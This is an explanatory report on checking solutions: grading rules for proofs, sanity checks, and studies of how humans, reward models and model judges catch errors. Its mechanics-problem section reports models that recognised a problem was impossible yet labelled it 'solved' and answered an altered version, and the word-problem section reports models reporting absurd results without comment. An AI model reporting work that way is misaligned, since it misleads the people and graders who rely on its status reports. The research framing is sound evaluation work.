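Mathematicians often leave out easy cases, and a grader who rejected every proof that did so would reject many good ones. Dekoninck and colleagues told their graders to mark a proof correct if it would earn at least 5 points out of 7. A proof loses about 1 point for missing an edge case that is easy to prove or disprove, so it can still pass with one or two such omissions. A proof that generalises from a pattern without proving the relevant properties counts as incorrect.

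The rule makes sense because a reader can quickly complete a proof that omits an easy edge case, but a reader who sees a pattern confirmed for a few values still has to find the main argument. The difficulty of the omitted cases matters more than their number. The incomplete proof about p² + 2 omits infinitely many primes, but one line settles all of them. It would probably pass under this rule, although a strict grader might object that half of the primes are too many to count as an edge case.

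The same proof would fail under Pandit and colleagues' rules for *Hard2Verify*, because the cases don't support the conclusion in its last step. It would probably score 0.5 on Shao and colleagues' scale, the score for sound overall logic with omitted details. Error rates from these sources are not directly comparable, because they count different omissions as errors.

A grader has to work out the missing case to know that it is easy. A similar problem is to find every prime p such that p² + p + 1 is also prime. For p = 3 the value is 13, which is prime. If p leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, then p² + p + 1 is a multiple of 3 greater than 3, so it is not prime. A solver might assume that remainder 2 works the same way, as it did for p² + 2, and conclude that p = 3 is the only answer. But p = 2 gives 7 and p = 5 gives 31, and both are prime.

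## Answers that fail a check against the whole problem

A sanity check compares the final answer with a condition that any correct answer must meet, without following the derivation. For example, trying p = 2 is enough to refute the claim about p² + p + 1.

### Kinds of sanity check

| Check | What the reader does | A wrong answer it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | puts the answer back into the problem | x = 4 for x² − 5x + 6 = 0, since the left side is then 2 |
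| Bounds | asks what range the answer must lie in | a probability of 1.2 |
| Parity | asks whether the answer must be even or odd | 48 as the sum of three odd numbers |
| Units | compares the units of the answer with those of the quantity | 2πr as the area of a circle, since 2πr is a length |
| Limiting case | lets one quantity become very large or very small | (a + b)/2 hours for two pipes to fill a tank together, when they take a and b hours alone: a very slow second pipe would delay the first |
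| Small case | tries the formula where the answer is easy to count | n(n − 2)/2 diagonals in a polygon with n sides, which gives a square four instead of two |

A failed check shows that the solution is wrong but not where the error is. Checks also vary in strength. Substituting a number into an equation settles whether the number is a solution. A units check is much weaker because it can't distinguish πr² from 3πr², which are both areas.

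Failing a check proves an answer wrong only if every correct answer must pass that check. For example, an average of 2.4 children per family isn't wrong because nobody has 0.4 of a child, since averages don't have to be whole numbers. The reader must also have understood the problem, since a correct answer to a misread problem will pass any check based on the same misreading.

### A round trip at two speeds

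A car travels 60 km at 30 km/h and returns by the same route at 60 km/h. What is its average speed for the whole trip? Here is a short solution.

1. The car travels at 30 km/h on the way out and 60 km/h on the way back.
2. The mean of 30 and 60 is 45.
3. The average speed is therefore 45 km/h.

An average speed must lie between the slowest and fastest speeds of the trip. The answer 45 lies between 30 and 60, so it passes this check. It also has the right units.

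An average speed of 45 km/h is inconsistent with the total distance. The outward journey takes 2 hours and the return takes 1, so the trip lasts 3 hours. At an average of 45 km/h the car would cover 45 × 3 = 135 km, but the trip is 120 km long. The correct average is 120/3 = 40 km/h.

The total check is stronger than the range check, but it takes nearly as much work as solving the problem. An easier check also works here. The car spends more time at 30 km/h than at 60 km/h, so its average speed must be closer to 30, which rules out the midpoint, 45.

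A limiting case tests the method as well as the answer. If the return speed were enormous, the return would take almost no time, but the outward journey would still take 2 hours, so the average for the 120 km could never exceed 60 km/h. But the mean of the two speeds would grow without limit as the return speed increased, so the rule in step 3 can't be right.

The total check alone wouldn't show that the rule caused the error. A solver who used the right method but took the total time to be 4 hours would answer 30 km/h and fail the same check.

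### How much a pass is worth

Suppose that a share p of answers are right, that right answers always pass a check, and that a share f of wrong answers pass it too. The probability that an answer is right, given that it passes, is

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

If 70% of answers are right and 40% of wrong ones pass, then out of 100 answers, 70 right ones and 12 wrong ones pass. A pass therefore raises the probability that an answer is right from 70% to 70/82, or about 85%.

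On harder problems, the same check leaves much more doubt. If only 20% of answers are right, a pass raises the probability to about 38%, so the answer is more likely wrong than right. A second check that also passes 40% of wrong answers would raise the original 85% to about 94%, but only if the errors of the two checks are independent. They may not be. The answer of 45 km/h, for example, passes both the range check and the units check.

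Mistakes in applying the check also matter. If the reader fails 5% of the correct answers in the first example, about one in six failed answers will be correct.

The value of f depends on the mistakes solvers make. For *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark since updated to test models from 2026, engineering experts read 137 wrong answers from four models and labelled each by its most fundamental error. They found almost no unit errors, so a units check would have caught few of these answers. Calculation slips were the largest group for every model. A bounds check would catch only large slips, and a solver that routinely checks bounds will already have removed many of those.

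### Plausible conclusions and good arguments

A sanity check tests whether an answer meets a condition that follows from the problem. It is easy to confuse with judging an argument by whether its conclusion seems plausible, but that judgment depends on what the reader expected, which may have little to do with the problem.

Suppose a rope fits tightly around the Earth's equator. If someone adds one metre to it and lifts it evenly all the way round, it rises by about 16 cm. Many people expect a gap far too small to see, so a reader who judges by plausibility may reject a correct solution. A circle's circumference is 2πr, so an extra metre adds 1/(2π) metres to the radius, whatever the radius was. Substitution confirms the answer, because raising the radius by 0.159 m lengthens the circumference by one metre.

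The opposite mistake is to excuse a bad argument because its conclusion is the expected one. In one response that Gull and colleagues print, the answer is about the expected size, but the calculation cannot produce it. The problem asks for the viscosity of sulfur hexafluoride gas at 430 K. The response divides 2.1155 × 10⁻⁵ by 3.128 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is about 6.8 × 10¹³, but writes the result as 6.762 × 10⁻⁵ pascal-seconds. The correct value is 2.139 × 10⁻⁵ pascal-seconds.

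Most engineers would have noticed a viscosity of 10¹³, which is absurd for a gas. But the value the model wrote has the right order of magnitude and is only about three times too high, so a reader who checked only its rough size would have accepted it. The model seems to have taken the exponent from typical gas viscosities rather than from the division, though the text alone can't establish that.

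A surprising result is a good reason to reread a solution, because most claims that contradict well-supported beliefs are wrong. But the surprise is evidence about the conclusion and doesn't show that any step is bad, just as an expected conclusion doesn't show that the steps are good.

### Absurd answers to word problems

School word problems offer a simple test of whether models check their answers against the real world. Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues gave 287 of them to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, in *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025). Each model answered each problem five times and was told only that it was solving a mathematical word problem. One researcher coded all 7,175 answers by hand, and a second coded 8% of them to test agreement.

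They sorted the problems into four types.

| Type | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 213 | sharing 36 cookies equally among 4 bags |
| Contextual, where a realistic answer needs knowledge of the world | 27 | how many 1 m planks someone can saw from planks 2.5 m long |
| Weird but solvable | 20 | counting female unicorns in Scotland |
| Nonsensical | 27 | finding a ship captain's age from the number of sheep and goats on board |

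In the plank problem, the correct answer is 8 whole 1 m pieces from four 2.5 m planks. Using only the total length of 10 m gives 10, but a check against the individual planks shows that each yields only two whole pieces.

OpenAI's o3 solved every standard problem in all five attempts. On the nonsensical problems, it calculated an answer without indicating any difficulty 29% of the time, and another 16% of the time it pointed out the difficulty but calculated an answer anyway. All five models declined to answer about a third of the nonsensical problems, mostly those like the captain's age, where the question clearly has nothing to do with the numbers.

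Two answers show the difference between missing an absurdity and ignoring it. In one, o3 calculated a person's savings over a harvest season of 1,181 weeks (more than 22 years) and reported $324,775 without comment. In the other, GPT-4.1 found that Jill had −3 peaches, called this unusual, and continued the calculation. GPT-4.1 had made a bounds check itself, but the failed check did not affect the answer it reported.

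Performance improved with newer models, though not steadily. On 39 classic problems from research on how children make sense of mathematics, the share of acceptable answers rose from 51% for GPT-3.5-turbo to 80% for GPT-5, which barely improved on o3. Models also did better when a problem required them to use its context. On contextual problems, the share of answers that took the real world into account rose from 47% for GPT-3.5-turbo to 85% for o3.

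Strohmaier and colleagues conclude that language models don't make sense of word problems, partly because of how the models generate text. The scores can't support so strong a claim, since they record what the models answered under one short prompt. That prompt may also have encouraged the models to produce a number. The researchers think a prompt asking for realistic answers would very likely raise the scores.

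Benchmarks can also encourage models to answer without checking whether the problem makes sense. Researchers found nine nonsensical problems in a random sample of 100 from SVAMP, a popular collection of arithmetic word problems. A grader that only compares numbers would mark a model wrong for pointing out that such a problem makes no sense.

### Impossible problems in mechanics

A solver can discover that the information in a problem is contradictory, which means the problem has no correct answer, and still report one. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it*, tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was solvable. The other changed one given value or assumption to make the situation impossible, for example by putting a load on a beam that would already have collapsed. The models were not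 warned that a problem might be flawed, but they could report each problem's status as "solved" or "cannot solve".

One pair concerns a beam resting on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. The left end lifts by a calculated 3.49 mm, but the flawed version includes a gauge reading that shows it moving down by 2.84 mm. GPT-6-Astra reported the contradiction and declined to solve the problem. Claude Fable 5.1 also described the contradiction, but it ignored the gauge reading, solved the rest and marked the problem as solved. Claude Sonnet 5 took the reading as proof that the end had stayed down, and Claude Haiku 4.5 based its answer on the reading.

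In the first round of tests, three models rejected all 30 flawed problems, while Haiku 4.5 rejected two. Models that were better at solving problems didn't always reject more flawed ones. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 separate problems and rejected 28 flawed ones, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected only seven.

Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of their 90 flawed problems. All 12 replies stated the flaw, so an engineer who read one in full would notice it, but a program that read only the status would record the problem as solved. Eleven of the replies answered a corrected version of the problem, and in five of those the correction appeared only in the prose. Substituting the answer back into the original problem would expose the mismatch, since the answer contradicts one of the given facts.

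The evidence is limited because other models, rather than human experts, judged whether the replies stated the flaw, although separate numerical checks confirmed the corrected answers. Also, eight of the 12 missed rejections came from the beam-and-bed problems, where ignoring a faulty gauge is a fairly natural way to fix them.

Yang and Wang later retested four models. In one set of prompts, they replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, without telling the models to check for defects.

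| Model | Flawed problems rejected, original format | Flawed problems rejected, new format | Solvable versions solved, original format | Solvable versions solved, new format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 | 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 | 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 | 25 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 | 7 |

The new format made a large difference to three models, which suggests that a single low score can partly reflect the required answer format. The new format may also have prompted the models to check more, since Opus 4.8 had not mentioned the flaw in most of its earlier failures. But three of the four models solved fewer of the solvable versions with it.

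The scores were also unstable. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in its first three runs, then only 12 with the same prompts about a day later. The researchers couldn't tell whether the provider had changed the model or the model's answers vary that much between runs.

### Right answers with flawed derivations

A sanity check can't catch a flawed derivation that ends in the right answer, because the right answer meets every necessary condition. Zheng and colleagues reported in December 2024 that such derivations were common on hard problems. The table gives the counts for all four sources.

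| Source of the problems | Right answers examined | Containing a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 200 | 7 (3.5%) |
| MATH (competitions) | 500 | 94 (18.8%) |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 (32.2%) |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 (51.8%) |

Zheng and colleagues required three matching labels from at most five experts for each solution, and discarded the roughly 30% of solutions that didn't get them. The shares exclude these solutions, so the true shares could be higher or lower.

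The benchmark also excludes solutions with a wrong final answer in which the experts found no wrong step. These made up less than 1% and came mostly from the Olympiad-level problems. For some, the experts probably missed an error or the answer key was wrong. Others may have been pure cases of whole-argument errors, where every step seems sound but the answer is wrong. The benchmark therefore can't measure how well judges handle these solutions.

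In January 2025, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tested whether process reward models could find the error in this benchmark's 521 solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. Nine of the 11 open models averaged below 40% across the four sources. Only the two models they were releasing averaged above 50%.

That average gives the seven grade-school solutions as much weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH. The last column below pools all 521 solutions instead, using counts calculated from the published percentages.

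| Process reward model | Average over the four sources | All 521 pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on Math-Shepherd's estimated labels | 3.8% | 3.6% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 27.8% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on human labels | 38.2% | 33.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (new) | 53.9% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (new) | 58.1% | 65.6% |

The first and third rows start from the same base model, so most of the difference between them probably comes from the training data. Estimated labels can mark a wrong step as correct if the solution later recovers, so a model trained on them learns to accept the errors in this test. For their new models, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues kept a training example only if a language model that checked the steps located the error in the same place as the estimate.

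The usual way of comparing process reward models hid this weakness. Researchers let each model choose the best of eight solutions and counted how often the chosen solution had the right answer, so a flawed solution with a right answer counted as a success. On that measure, a model trained on the researchers' own estimated labels did slightly better than the one trained on human labels, 65.9% to 64.9%, although it was much worse at locating errors.

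### Slips inside correct engineering answers

Gull and colleagues later tested models on engineering problems, where a program can verify much of the derivation. They wrote 150 templates that each generate problems and the correct value of every intermediate quantity. Eleven models answered 2,250 problems each. The five best scored between 96.9% and 98.8% on final answers, and most of the differences between them were not statistically significant.

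Two checks look for wrong steps in responses that reach the right answer. The first recomputes every calculation it can read from the numbers shown in the response. The second has a language model label each remaining step, given the problem, the correct steps and the response.

The arithmetic check flagged 0.6% to 23.2% of correct answers, depending on the model. An expert judged 189 of the flags and confirmed 171, so most are real errors. The rates don't show which models are more careful, because the check can find more errors when a model writes out more of its arithmetic.

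In a separate study, experts labelled every step of 300 responses by five other models. Together the two checks found only 36% of the wrong steps that the experts marked inside correct answers. Only seven of the second check's 15 flags inside correct answers marked a real error. The researchers also tried three open process reward models, including the two that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues released. About three in four of the best model's flags inside correct answers were false.

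Most of these flawed steps were less serious than the ones that can invalidate a proof. Of the 178 behind correct answers, 175 were calculation slips. One of the researchers' examples gives 0.95300 for a power whose value is 0.95263, an error of about 0.04%. A numerical answer passes the check if it is within 0.2% of the correct value, so a slip like this can easily leave the final answer acceptable.

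Because the sample contained almost no conceptual errors behind correct answers, Gull and colleagues created some by misstating a rule, criterion or formula in each of 60 sound responses, without changing any digit. The checks that run without a language model flagged none of them. Four language models, shown each altered step, labelled at most about a third of them as errors. The calculations still agree with one another and with the correct answer, so a reader can find the mistake only by knowing the rule.

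## What human readers catch

Some researchers have shown people a single step of an argument, and others have shown them the whole argument. The studies used different readers and material, so comparing their detection rates directly would mean little. But each study shows which errors people tend to miss when they see that much of the argument.

### Film reviews judged one step at a time

In January 2020, the research organisation Ought published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, which tested whether people who each see only a small part of an argument can judge it together. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using short quotations from the review. A second expert added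 quotations that might undermine the argument.

Each argument had three versions, which Ought calls depths. At depth 0, participants saw only the claim. At depth 1, the argument was a single step containing the claim and the quotations for and against it. At depth 2, it had about four steps. One led from subclaims to the main claim, and each of the others led from quotations to one subclaim. A participant saw one step, without the review or the other steps, and estimated how likely its claim was to be true.

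At least four people judged each step. Ought counted a step as passing if a chosen percentile of their estimates exceeded a chosen threshold, and an argument passed only if all its steps did. The table uses the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims at each depth while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true.

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
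|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

At depth 0, the baseline, participants performed at chance. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose between true and false, they got 20 of 51 claims right. The 55% in the table is no better than chance either, since rejecting every claim would score 51% and Ought fitted the settings to the same data.

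Stepwise judging therefore beat the baseline by at most 14 percentage points. Most of its success came from rejecting arguments, and at depth 2 it also rejected 14 of the 24 arguments for true claims. The result was also fragile, since accuracy at depth 2 was 67%, 59% and 55% under three other settings.

The fragility came from participants giving very different estimates for the same step. The average estimate was above 50% for most steps, even those with false claims. The best setting for depth 2 used the 1st percentile of the estimates and a threshold of 23%, so in practice one very doubtful participant could reject an argument that everyone else believed.

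### What a single step could reveal

Ought's design can expose a claim that doesn't follow from the evidence beside it, but it can expose a quotation that means something else in context only if the second expert finds another short quotation that supplies the context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats", which the reviewer meant as insults to immature adults. The review made this clear, for instance by mentioning that one activist was a college graduate, but the clues were too scattered to fit into a 200-character rebuttal.

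Readers would probably also have missed a conflict between quotations in different steps, because nobody judged those quotations together. The people who judged the main claim saw all the subclaims and could have noticed a conflict among them, but they were told to assume that every subclaim was true.

Participants also missed errors that they had enough information to find. Ought examined nine false claims that passed under one setting, and in eight of them participants had overlooked a missing piece of evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the review emphasised the film's politics and that the reviewer was excited to see the film spread. None of them established that he wanted the politics to spread, and he was actually praising the film's artistic treatment of history.

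That is a local error in this report's terms, because a careful reader could find it within the step. The second expert may well have noticed it but could not report it, because a rebuttal had to be a quotation and the review did not mention the gap in the argument. Huang and Yang's examiner has a similar limitation, because it has to quote the phrase where each fault occurs.

Dividing the text also made some true claims hard to support. Six of the 12 true claims that failed under the same setting had ambiguous or indirect evidence. A reviewer can convey approval over a whole paragraph without stating it in any one sentence, so a few short quotations from that paragraph will look like weak evidence.

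Nobody in the experiment judged a complete depth-2 argument, and only the experts read the reviews, so the experiment can't show how much accuracy people lost by seeing one step at a time. The closest comparison is depth 1, where the single step was the whole argument, but that argument was shorter and had no subclaims. Ought says its results don't show whether depths 1 and 2 differ significantly. Two other weaknesses are that Ought's employees wrote the claims and that many participants judged more than one step of the same argument, although Ought excluded judgments from people who said this had influenced them.

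### Errors in complete explanations

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave complete arguments to 800 crowd workers in the United States. Each worker saw one image, a short description of a social situation, and an AI model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The workers then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

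The researchers took explanations that two annotators and a model had checked for errors, left some unchanged, and planted one error in each of the others. For an omission, they deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on and edited the surrounding text so it still read smoothly. For a contradiction, they reversed a claim so it conflicted with the rest of the reasoning. For a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that was in neither the image nor the description.

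| Explanation | Readers who reported an error | Mean agreement | Mean trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers didn't have to say what the error was, so some of the correct reports were probably lucky guesses. If 15.5% of readers would report an error whether or not the explanation had one, the share who really detected an omission is (39.4 − 15.5)/(100 − 15.5), or about 28%. The same correction gives 63% for contradictions and 60% for hallucinations.

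Park and colleagues suggest that omissions are harder to catch than contradictions or invented details because the reader has to notice something that isn't on the page. They also suggest that readers may have thought the missing premise too obvious to mention. Supplying a true premise without noticing is a minor mistake at most, so the 39.4% may understate how well people find omissions that matter.

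Readers were also less likely to report an error when the explanation used confident phrases such as "without doubt" (40.5%) than when its wording was neutral (47.0%) or hedged (50.4%). Their agreement and trust barely changed with the wording.

### Agreement with the verdict

Readers who agreed with the verdict were somewhat less likely to report an error (r = −0.29), and those who trusted the system were even less likely to report one (r = −0.45). Readers reported errors before they gave their ratings, so finding an error may have lowered their agreement. Park and colleagues say their results don't show that agreement reduces attention.

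Comparing the two verdicts is a better test, because the researchers controlled which verdict each explanation gave. Half of the explanations ended with the verdict that the benchmark's human labels supported, and half with the opposite one.

| Explanation | Reported an error, verdict matched the label | Reported an error, verdict opposed the label |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
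| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 51% | 78% |

A verdict that opposed the label led readers to report errors more often in every kind of explanation, including 23 percentage points more often in those with no planted error. Readers seem to have taken the verdict as evidence about the reasoning, which made them more suspicious but not much better at telling flawed reasoning from sound. For omissions, the gap in report rates between flawed and unaltered explanations was 27 points when the verdict matched the label and 21 points when it didn't. For contradictions, it was 51 and 55 points, respectively.

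Some of those extra reports are reasonable, since a wrong answer shows that there is an error somewhere. When a flawed argument reached the right answer, readers had no such clue, and fewer than a third of them reported an omission.

### The same explanations judged by models

Park and colleagues also asked six models that can process images to find the errors. The pattern was similar. Depending on the model, they detected 30% to 68% of omissions, 70% to 94% of contradictions and 50% to 88% of hallucinations.

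The researchers asked a model the same question five times about each explanation in a subset of 50 per type. It identified omissions in 28.4% of the attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, five attempts would catch about 81% of omissions at least once. The model caught only 42%, so it evidently missed many of the same omissions every time. This bears on systems like Huang and Yang's, which accept a proof after several passes by the same examiner, although nobody knows whether the figures would be similar for proofs.

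The wording of the prompt mattered much more. The researchers compared three prompts. The first asked only whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, the second defined the three error types, and the third defined them and also told the judge to look for a missing premise.

| Prompt | Sound explanations wrongly flagged | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Hallucinations caught |
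|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| Lists the error types | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Aimed at omissions | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

Listing the error types in the prompt more than doubled the detection of omissions without adding false alarms. The judge could find most of the omissions, but it scored low under the generic prompt because it often didn't check for them or didn't count them as errors.

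Aiming the prompt at omissions made the judge catch more of them but also reject more sound explanations. Suppose a judge reads 1,000 explanations, 100 with an omission and 900 sound. With the list of error types, it catches 79 omissions and wrongly flags 180 sound explanations. With the prompt aimed at omissions, it catches 90 and wrongly flags 450, which is about 25 more false rejections for each extra catch. If half of the explanations had omissions, there would be only about three more false rejections for each extra catch, so the best prompt depends on how common omissions are.

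For omissions, the F1 score is 0.45 with the generic prompt, 0.79 with the list and 0.64 with the prompt aimed at omissions. The last prompt caught the most omissions, but its false alarms brought its score below the list's. It was also worse than the list at finding the other two types of error, perhaps because it directed the judge too narrowly towards missing premises. Developers who report that a new prompt catches more omissions should also report how many complete solutions it rejects.

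### From moral scenarios to mathematics

These rates may not apply to mathematics. Most people have an opinion about a moral situation before they read any reasoning about it, but someone reading a solution to a hard problem often has no idea what the answer should be, so the verdict may influence them less. Park and colleagues chose moral scenarios partly because they expected them to be a worst case, with no clear way to check the answer and images that make a flawed story more convincing.

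The omissions also differ. Park and colleagues deleted a supporting sentence, which left a gap between two neighbouring steps. A proof that leaves out a case may have no such gap, because its remaining steps can still follow from one another. That may make a missing case harder to notice. But a reader can establish that a case is missing from a proof by listing the possibilities and checking them off, while there is rarely an agreed list of considerations for a moral argument.

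The readers in the experiment were not specialists and took a median of 6.8 minutes, whereas a mathematician may spend hours grading a proof. The mathematicians who examined Aletheia's solutions to the Erdős problems found misreadings that the system's own verifier had accepted.

### Six proofs and thirty readers

In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts* (2003), education researchers Selden and Selden gave eight undergraduates four student-written arguments for one theorem and found that they had very little ability to tell which were proofs. The undergraduates tended to focus on surface features such as notation and calculation.

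In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Inglis and Alcock compared 12 research mathematicians with 18 first-year undergraduates, using the same four arguments and two others. The first four are purported proofs that if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n. Each person read the complete proofs on a screen, with no time limit, and judged whether each was valid.

| Proof | How it argues | Mathematicians who accepted it | Students who accepted it |
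|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | uses n for two different numbers and makes algebra mistakes | 0 of 12 | 9 of 18 |
| 2 | supposes n is not a multiple of 3 and treats both possible remainders | 7 of 12 | 11 of 18 |
| 3 | goes from "3 divides n × n" to "3 divides n" without a reason | 5 of 12 | 4 of 18 |
| 4 | assumes n = 3m and shows that n² is a multiple of 3 | 0 of 12 | 11 of 18 |
| 5 | derives the integral of 1/x as a limit of other integrals | 6 of 12 | 11 of 18 |
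| 6 | uses a false statement about prime factors to prove that infinitely many primes have the form 4k + 1 | 0 of 12 | 8 of 18 |

Proof 4 comes closest to a whole-argument error. Its main calculation is correct, but it shows that if n is a multiple of 3 then so is n², which is the converse of the theorem. No mathematician accepted the proof, while most of the students did. However, a mathematician could have rejected it without thinking about the converse, because two individual lines are also faulty. One says "then n = 3m" as if this followed from n² being a multiple of 3, which is what the proof was supposed to show. The last line claims that m is a multiple of 3, which doesn't follow.

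Proof 6 contains a local error, the false claim that every number with remainder 1 on division by 4 has a prime factor with the same remainder. The number 9 is a counterexample, because its only prime factor is 3. Eight students accepted this proof, and 11 accepted Proof 4. A difference of three students, on proofs of different theorems, is far too small to show that the wrong direction of argument in Proof 4 was harder to catch than the false statement in Proof 6.

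The students spent 55% of their reading time on formulae, and the mathematicians spent 45%. Inglis and Alcock suggest that the students paid too little attention to the words, which express most of the logic. That would help explain the result for Proof 4, since the equations in its calculation are all true and the problem is in what the proof assumes and concludes.

### When mathematicians disagree

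The mathematicians were unanimous about the three proofs with clear mistakes and divided about the other three. In an earlier study, *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, Weber (2008) asked eight mathematicians to judge the first four proofs, and they were unanimous about only two.

Some of the disagreement was about how much a proof may leave to the reader. Proof 3 is correct if it can rely on the fact that a prime dividing a product must divide one of the factors. A grader who supplies that fact will accept the proof, but one who thinks proving it is the whole point of the exercise will reject it. Proof 2 covers both remainders, but five mathematicians still rejected it. One said it had most of the ingredients of a proof, but not in the right order.

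One objection to Proof 5 required a view of the whole argument. The proof derives the logarithm from a limit that gives the exponential function. A mathematician pointed out that textbooks usually define the logarithm by the integral in question and use that definition to prove the facts about the limit. She suspected that the argument could work but couldn't tell which definitions it started from. If it started from the usual ones, it could be circular.

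These disagreements limit what any benchmark can measure. If competent mathematicians split six to six over a short proof, we can't simply call a model judge right or wrong for rejecting it. Inglis and Alcock couldn't tell whether their mathematicians had different standards or some had missed problems that others noticed. A discussion between the two sides might have settled this, but the study didn't include one.

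### Line by line or as a whole

For *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011) interviewed nine successful research mathematicians and combined their answers with Weber's earlier study. They describe three ways of reading a proof. A reader can rely on the authority of a journal and its referees, check each line against the previous ones ("zooming in"), or group the lines into larger moves and ask whether those moves would establish the theorem ("zooming out").

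One mathematician said that he first asks whether the theorem is likely to be true and what the author would need to show. He then looks for the main idea, and if it works, he expects the details to work too. He doesn't always check every step, even as a referee. A reader who starts this way knows in advance what the proof has to contain, which should help them notice a misread problem or a missing case. But they could easily miss a false statement in the details.

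Weber and Mejia-Ramos cite estimates by other writers that half of published proofs contain logical errors, although most of the theorems are true. They suggest that mathematicians are better at judging methods than details. Another possible explanation is that mathematicians often have good reasons to believe a theorem before they try to prove it, so the theorem can be true even if nobody checks the proof carefully.

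All nine mathematicians also said that trying examples increased their confidence in a proof. In Weber's study, one participant was unsure about an assertion but accepted it, and then the whole proof, after checking a single case.

These accounts come from what mathematicians say they do. Inglis and Alcock recorded where their participants looked and found little support for the idea of zooming out. If readers first skimmed a proof for its structure, they should have looked at the last line early. On average, the mathematicians first looked at it after 50% of their reading time, and the students after 66%. The mathematicians moved their eyes between lines about 50% more often than the students, but the extra movements were mostly between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were working out why each line followed from the one before.

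Weber and Mejía-Ramos (2013) replied that the averages hid differences between individual readings, and that the same data suggested frequent skimming. Inglis and Alcock answered in *Skimming* (2013) that a single early glance at the last line isn't evidence of skimming. In one recording, a mathematician's eyes landed on that line after 0.6% of the reading time and didn't return to it until 51%. Inglis and Alcock examined every mathematician's full record for Proof 5 and found that the fastest first reading took about 30% of the total time.

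Their answer is convincing for these short proofs, but mathematicians might still skim longer ones. Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, recorded mathematicians reading entire research papers and again found no evidence of skimming. Mathematicians might also skim when they want to understand a proof but not when they want to check it. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, asked experts and novices to read for each purpose and found that the purpose made a negligible difference to how they read. Surveys have not resolved the conflict. A follow-up to the interviews with the same main title, *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (2014), found that 118 mathematicians largely agreed with the original nine, but this is also evidence about what mathematicians report.

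Mathematicians may still consider a proof as a whole even if they don't skim it. A reader who remembers the theorem can compare the last line with it without looking back, and an eye tracker would miss the comparison. Mathematicians also reached the last line with half of their reading time left, compared with about a third for the students, so they had more time to reread with the complete argument in mind.

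Some line-by-line checks require the reader to remember earlier text. Selden and Selden (2000), in *Proof, Validation, and Trains of Thought*, give the example of a passage that begins "Let x be a number" to prove something about every number. The reader has to make sure that x didn't already have a meaning. A mathematician can do that from memory in an eight-line proof, but in a long paper she may have to search for earlier uses of the letter.

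## What stepwise and whole-solution model judges catch

A language model can process a long proof at once, so checking whether a letter was used earlier should take it less effort than it takes a mathematician. Whether it checks depends partly on its prompt. Several research teams have compared models that judge a solution piece by piece with models that judge it as a whole, and the piecewise judges usually did better.

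A stepwise judge can catch more flawed solutions overall than a whole-solution judge but fewer of those with whole-argument errors. Suppose a test set has 100 flawed solutions, 90 with a local error and 10 with a whole-argument error. The stepwise judge catches 72 of the 90 and 2 of the 10, for a total of 74. The whole-solution judge catches 54 of the 90 and 6 of the 10, for a total of 60.

The inference also fails if the stepwise judge can see the whole solution. Its score then reflects the benefit of focusing on one step while seeing the others, and a judge that sees only the one step might do much worse.

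Detection rates for each error type would avoid both problems, and Song and colleagues' scores for planted contradictions partly avoid them. The experiments below record whether a solution is right, how many points it deserves, or where its first mistake is, but they don't sort the mistakes into the four types. Their implications for whole-argument errors therefore depend on the material and the prompts.

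### One answer per solution or one per step

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues ran an early version of the comparison in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023). Their dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, contains 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five kinds of puzzle: sorting words, tracking objects as they change places, deducing an order from clues, multi-step arithmetic, and closing sequences of brackets. Human annotators marked the first mistake in solutions to the first four kinds, and a program did the same for most of the bracket solutions.

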